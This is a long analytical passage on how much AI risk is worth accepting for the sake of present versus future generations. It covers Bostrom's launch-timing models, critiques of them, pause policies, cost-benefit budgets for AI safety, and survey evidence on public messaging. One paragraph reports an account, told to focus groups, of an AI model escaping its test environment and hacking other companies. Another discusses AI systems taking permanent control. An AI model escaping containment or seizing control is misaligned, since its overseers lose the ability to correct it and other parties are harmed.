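How much people lose by waiting depends on whether safe AI would stop them from dying. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, a one-year delay at a 20% risk has to lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.6. If AI only made people richer, high risks would not be worth taking. At a 2% risk, which people might accept for growth alone, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 points to break even (with θ at 2, growth of 10% and an average of 40 years left to live).

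Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. In his 60-year case, the much smaller gain still justifies a substantial risk, but the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33%. In that case, if the risk is 20%, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, even at his high death rate.

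Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. He expects such medical advances to take time, since new treatments need trials and must then reach the whole world. The same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's treatments, though perhaps by less.

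Some people think that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. On this view, the benefits of AI are smaller and the young have more to lose from a failed launch, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He adds that even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

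### Long averages and few survivors

Life expectancy is an average, and when the risk is high, almost nobody would live for close to the average time. If the risk is 96%, launching gives people 56 more years on average, but there is a 96% chance that they all die immediately. The average is above 40 years only because the 4% chance of success is multiplied by 1,400 years. This resembles the problem of fanaticism in the all-generations calculation, although the probabilities here are much larger.

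In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of people who die at launch. On that reading, a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% very long lives scores the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the second is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

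Bostrom has answered that the 97% result shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His later models include caution and other factors. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even when the expected numbers match, and that people who care about equality may object to the unequal results of such a lottery.

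These are fair replies to the comparison with murder, but they don't solve the problem with the average. His later models still sometimes favour launching at a high risk, and the same deal can be described at 32% as easily as at 97%. Jones acknowledges that his own model treats the death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

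Both models also leave out futures that are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the maximum acceptable risk. But Bostrom notes that a badly aligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. His limit applies only to the chance of death, so people could accept a chance of misalignment higher than that limit.

### Children, humanity and consent

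Even among people alive now, interests differ. An 85-year-old may never benefit from AI if it arrives in ten years, while a healthy teenager can easily wait. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable should. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier still. Jones similarly concludes that people who consume little gain more from growth and so have more reason to accept risk for it.

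But most people don't care only about themselves. A grandmother might want AI delayed for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that grandchildren also love their grandparents and might want AI sooner for their sake, so concern for family roughly cancels out. This works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover people's hopes for grandchildren not yet born or their wish for humanity to continue, which his paper leaves for later work.

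In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this a serious omission. He accepts that Bostrom states the restriction openly, but accuses him of using it to disown reckless conclusions. Häggström also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He thinks few ordinary people, if asked, would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. This is a guess, since nobody has run such a survey, but it is no weaker than the assumption that people want to maximise their expected years of life.

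Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the present-lives standard as his complete view. He thinks it may deserve some delegates in a moral parliament, and that philosophers can usefully study one standard at a time. He also notes that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. This is true, but most citizens still care whether humanity goes extinct, so a calculation based on their own preferences should include what they would pay to prevent extinction for other people's sake.

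Häggström's strongest complaint is about consent. A patient decides whether to have risky surgery, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people whose lives a launch would put at risk. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but he doesn't demand unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

A defender of speed could reply that people dying of cancer haven't consented to a delay either. The two cases aren't quite equal, because a delay leaves those patients with the illness they already had, while a launch exposes healthy people to a new danger. Still, their deaths count against waiting, and a fair vote would have to include these patients.

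### Pauses in practice

Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In them, one person can set the launch date, but in reality companies and governments compete, and an attempt to slow AI may change much more than the date. A pause could push the work into secret military projects or towards less careful developers. If it came too early, it could discredit later warnings. Faster chips could also accumulate during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it ends. Enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of state power.

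The possibility that a pause backfires raises the break-even reduction in risk, as it does for spending. If the risk is 20%, a one-year pause that could not backfire would have to lower it by 0.6 percentage points to break even. If the pause instead had a 30% chance of raising the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, it would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 points when it worked.

The danger of backfiring varies with the type of pause. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would be short, however, because leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may exempt military work. An international ban with inspections could cover military work too, but it would be the hardest of the three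 to lift. He also suggests a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

A temporary pause might also never end. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer to wait another few decades, each new group of leaders could postpone the launch again. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international authority could keep renewing the delay. For people now alive, a pause that never ended would have the same result as never launching, and would be worthwhile only if the risk stayed above the maximum they could accept.

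## What does concern for future generations add to the case for AI safety?

Saving present lives is enough to justify $10 billion of AI safety work if the work is even modestly effective, so concern for future generations matters mostly for larger budgets and more painful measures. Shulman and Thornley think longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, should have only a limited role in those decisions. They compare a strong longtermist government policy with a cost-benefit one. The first assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The second funds every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They claim that voters would reject the strong longtermist policy, and that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist one would.

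### Sacrifices voters would reject

The claim about voters is convincing. A strong longtermist government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that raised existential risk even slightly. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would live permanently isolated and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending that did little to reduce existential risk, including Social Security, parks and many kinds of medical care. Strict limits on new technology could also deprive people of cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley expect such a government to lose the support of most of its citizens, and they see moral objections to imposing the policy even if a government could do so.

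A cost-benefit policy requires much less sacrifice from people, because it is based largely on what they would pay for their own safety. Governments still neglect it. Someone who campaigns for a safer world bears the full burden of campaigning but gets a tiny share of the benefit, and politicians win few votes by preventing disasters that most people don't expect. Shulman and Thornley would like longtermists to do this campaigning, because longtermists are willing to make sacrifices for other people.

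### Does a cost-benefit policy reduce the risk almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley argue that the best measures against existential risk also save present lives cheaply enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. AI safety research, which is near the top of many longtermists' lists, passes it. Measures that fail the test, they argue, are much less effective at reducing existential risk. They illustrate this with a graph but say that the exact positions of the measures are provisional, so the argument depends on their judgement of which measures fail the test.

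The other reason is that safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that detects new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other lowers it by only 0.25 percentage points.

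The overlap is large in this example because the measure already in place halves the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package is much weaker. It would remove about a twentieth of the decade's 1.85% risk on their cautious estimate and about a quarter on their preferred one. A further measure that could halve the whole risk would lower it by 0.93 percentage points on its own. After the package, it would still lower the risk by 0.88 points on the cautious estimate or 0.68 on the preferred one, so overlap alone can't make further spending nearly worthless. Some measures also make each other more effective. For example, a reliable test for deception in AI systems does more good if a law requires developers to use it.

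Returns also diminish because funders pay for the best projects first. To estimate roughly how much this matters, we can use Hazem's assumption that each doubling of the field's total effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. The table starts from a 10% risk and total effort to date worth $2.25 billion.

| Extra spending on AI safety | Risk that remains | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
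| $10 billion | 8.8% | 1.2 |
| $100 billion | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| $1 trillion | 6.4% | 3.6 |
| $13 trillion | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| $290 trillion | 4.2% | 5.8 |

Once spending reaches $13 trillion, another $10 billion lowers the risk by only 3 in a million, so a government that counts only living Americans should stop there. The last row shows the reduction from spending everything the United States produces in ten years. On this curve, the cost-benefit policy achieves about four fifths of that reduction, which supports Shulman and Thornley.

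But $13 trillion is about $38,000 per American, and few voters would accept that either. A government that stopped at the $10 billion in Shulman and Thornley's package would achieve only a fifth of the possible reduction. So on these numbers, the budget that voters would accept is much smaller than the one that would reduce the risk almost as much as a longtermist policy. Nobody knows whether the 5% would hold through a dozen doublings, and if returns fall faster, the two budgets are closer together.

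"Almost as much" also refers to the size of the risk, not the value of reducing it. The last 1.1 percentage points in the table are worth about 100 trillion lives to someone who expects 10¹⁶ future people. That person has reason to accept the cost-benefit policy only because a democracy won't adopt the other one.

### What present lives don't pay for

Some measures do little for people alive now but could matter a great deal later. Shulman and Thornley call these pure longtermist goods. Their main example is refuges, which are large, well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

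Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe this decade kills everyone outside it. The refuge saves 100 lives in expectation, which are worth $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If it costs more than that, it isn't worth building when we count only people alive today. If we also count future generations, the 10,000 survivors matter mainly because they could have descendants, so a far more expensive refuge would be worthwhile.

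Refuges are probably more useful against pandemics and nuclear war than against AI, because a hostile AI system might look for survivors. So for AI, the spending that only future lives could justify is mostly on measures that cost too much per present life saved. A $1 trillion programme has to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even for living Americans. If it lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, it doesn't break even for them, but it saves future lives for about a dollar each if there will be 10¹⁶ of them.

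By contrast, Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war this century is about 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so preventing nuclear war is a good way to save present lives but a less effective way to protect the long-term future. With the same total budget, a longtermist government would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

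### Five dollars a head

Shulman and Thornley would let longtermism influence government spending through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would pay to uphold moral commitments that bring them no direct benefit. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose wellbeing when governments override their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should include this loss.

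American agencies have done something similar. The Department of Justice justified a rule on access to public buildings partly by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even a few cents each would be enough. In justifying a rule against prison rape, the department also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989, an appeals court rejected a method of measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

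If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Shulman and Thornley argue that the usual reason for leaving out what people would pay for each other's safety doesn't apply here, because future generations won't bear any of the cost of today's refuges.

Over ten years, $5 a head comes to $16.5 billion, more than the $10 billion cost of the AI programme. Altruistic contributions this small could therefore pay for the programme even if the government ignored every present life it might save. But the same $5 can't pay for both refuges and AI safety. People might also offer $5 to almost any good cause, so their answers would be weak evidence of how much they value a 3-in-a-million reduction in risk. The $5 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real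 amount.

### What people think about extinction

Most people, but not an overwhelming majority, think human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* surveyed people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. Across three samples, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither. People who answered "neither" may be willing to pay little to protect the long-term future, though they might still pay to save their own lives.

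People also tend to judge extinction mainly by its death toll. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most agreed that humanity should prevent extinction, but according to Shulman and Thornley, only 23% found it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity but was followed by recovery. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley reasonably conclude that longtermist arguments could change many minds, although agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice.

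Plenty of evidence shows that people care about future generations in general. *Responsibility to future generations* combines four surveys from 34 countries and finds that people care even when it means giving up benefits for people alive now. This concern hardly varies with political ideology, age or gender. However, the surveys asked about the welfare of people who will exist, not whether it would be a loss if they never did. Concern also fades with distance, as participants in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* gave less to more distant generations when dividing resources between them.

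Greater concern for future generations may not make people willing to pay more. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, in some cases from their own future child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. AI safety might be different, but advocates shouldn't assume that increasing empathy will raise altruistic willingness to pay.

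### Ord's reply

Toby Ord is sympathetic to the present-lives case but disputes that longtermist arguments lead to extreme sacrifice. He points out that many moral views have a special reason to avoid extinction. For example, someone may see humanity as a partnership that has lasted 10,000 generations and feel strongly that ours must not be the one to end it, a reason that doesn't depend on multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by a small probability.

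Even if everyone matters equally, whenever they live, it does not follow that we must make vast sacrifices for future generations. Most people believe that foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens, but few conclude that a government may impoverish its citizens to help foreigners. Moral theories can limit how much people must give up for others, and how much a government may force them to give up. Ord's own proposals are modest. He has suggested that the world increase its spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, until it spends more on this than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually spend 1% of world output.

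Thornley answers that he and Shulman were criticising only the best-known longtermist argument, which is based on the enormous number of possible future people. He accepts that other versions don't lead to extreme sacrifice, but says a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each $1 billion it spends. This is a good answer, because a sense of duty to 10,000 earlier generations doesn't imply any particular break-even probability. But cost-benefit analysis doesn't imply one either until someone has chosen a value of life and a discount rate. Measuring the altruistic willingness to pay of people who share Ord's reasons could also put a number on those reasons.

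Ord also doubts that present lives justify as much as Shulman and Thornley claim. Their package passes the cautious version of the test only narrowly on average, so its least effective parts probably fail, and a government that relied on the test alone would fund less than the full $400 billion. Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and uses a value of life about a fifth as high. The package would fail there by a factor of about 25, because the cautious threshold would rise from 0.062 percentage points to about 1.5, which is most of the decade's risk. The $10 billion of AI work is easier to justify, since Britain would need it to remove about 4% of the decade's AI risk.

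Thornley replies that the cautious case deliberately used low values, and that countries can share the cost. Ord's objection still weakens the claim that a cost-benefit policy does almost as well as a longtermist one, because longtermism can add more when the cost-benefit policy funds less.

Ord and Thornley disagree less about how to persuade people. Ord thinks cost-benefit analysis bores or repels many voters and politicians, and that great leaders often appeal to moral ideals the public doesn't yet share. Thornley says the cost-benefit test is meant to determine what governments should fund, and that longtermist arguments are welcome if they help get measures that pass it funded.

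### Do advocates need longtermism at all?

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had a similar debate in 2022. In *Post 45*, Neel Nanda (2022) argued that introductions to the movement should leave out longtermism. He thinks most moral views already imply that reducing AI risk is important if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime. Nanda works on AI safety, although he is sceptical of the total view and cares much less about people in the distant future than about people alive now.

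The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the same case more bluntly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He argues that AI could kill readers under about 50 and everyone they know, so there is no need to convince them that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the near future rarely disagree in practice.

In support, he calculates that a one in a million chance of preventing everyone's death saves about 7,000 lives in expectation, and that GiveWell's charities could save that many for about $30 million. He doubts that longtermists would ever pay $30 million for such a small reduction in risk, because the money could probably achieve much more. At that price, a reduction of one basis point costs $3 billion. Several published estimates are well above this, including Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion. At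 those prices, longtermists and other donors would disagree about whether the reduction is worth funding.

Nanda's argument has a similar gap, because a 1% risk doesn't show how much a donor's money would reduce it. To save as many present lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities, $1 billion would have to remove between 0.2% and 0.4% of that risk. Nanda accepts that people who reject his probabilities may need longtermism much more to justify work on AI safety.

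William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, prefers to promote the goal of a good long-term future rather than one means to it. People who care only about extinction in their own lifetimes might lose interest if AI progress slowed, or overlook the danger that someone uses well-controlled AI to lock in bad values permanently. They might also decide that AI's benefits to themselves, such as a vastly longer life, are worth the risk, and campaign to build it faster.

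### Which case persuades the public?

No recent study seems to have compared the two arguments for AI safety directly. The closest evidence comes from older message tests by Rethink Priorities, reported by MacAskill, in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with educated members of the public. Two of the three best messages mentioned children or grandchildren, who could appear in either argument.

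More recent tests suggest that people respond best to harms they can already picture. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, none of which was future generations. The study comes from campaigners who favour concrete messages, and it measures only which messages people prefer, so messages about existential risk could still persuade some people despite coming last.

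Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a real incident can make catastrophe seem plausible. In July, Engagious told focus groups about warnings from the heads of AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, it replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. The account was much more persuasive, and it horrified many participants. Focus groups are small, and the August groups heard a rewritten script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

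Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch". Advocates of measures like these may not need to convince voters that AI could cause extinction, let alone that policy should take people in the distant future into account.

Campaigners can also warn about both present and future harms. The University of Zurich describes experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as concerned about its present harms.

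### Loss of control and delay

Shulman and Thornley's claim is strongest for research that makes AI systems do what people intend, which protects both present lives and the long-term future. It is weaker for AI than for other dangers in two cases.

If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, a government that counted only deaths would see no loss. If four fifths of the existential risk from AI is non-fatal, an existential catastrophe from AI is five times as likely as one that kills people. With nuclear war, a catastrophe that kills people is more likely than an existential one. A cost-benefit policy would therefore spend too little on reducing AI risk by longtermist standards, particularly on measures that only keep people in control. Altruistic willingness to pay could make up some of the difference, because citizens may care whether their descendants govern themselves,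 and many of these measures cost little.

Delay is a harder case because its main harm is lost lives. At a 20% risk, a one-year pause has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to break even for people alive now, if safe AI would end most deaths. If all generations count, the break-even reduction is 0.06 points or less. If the pause would lower the risk by 0.3 points, a cost-benefit policy would rule it out, giving up three times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley cautiously expect from their whole $400 billion package. The two policies therefore differ over what could be one of the largest risk reductions available, and diminishing returns don't make the difference small.

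The pause falls short by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $30,000 per person at $10 million per life. To accept the pause for the sake of future generations, each person would have to be willing to pay that much for their benefit, so $5 each would not be enough.

But participants in the Engagious groups didn't believe many of the promises about AI's benefits for health and longevity. Voters who doubt that AI will cure them expect to lose little by waiting, so they might support a pause that fails a cost-benefit test based on Bostrom's assumptions. What voters accept could then differ from what cost-benefit analysis recommends, although Shulman and Thornley expect the two to match.

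They also ask longtermists to commit to the cost-benefit policy, which includes altruistic willingness to pay, and not to lobby for more, even in private. Otherwise, they say, people will suspect longtermists of wanting to burden the living for the sake of the future, and may exclude them from politics altogether. A longtermist gives up fairly little by agreeing to this for research budgets, but in the case of a pause, the commitment could mean opposing the measure that would do most for future generations, unless enough living people also wanted it.
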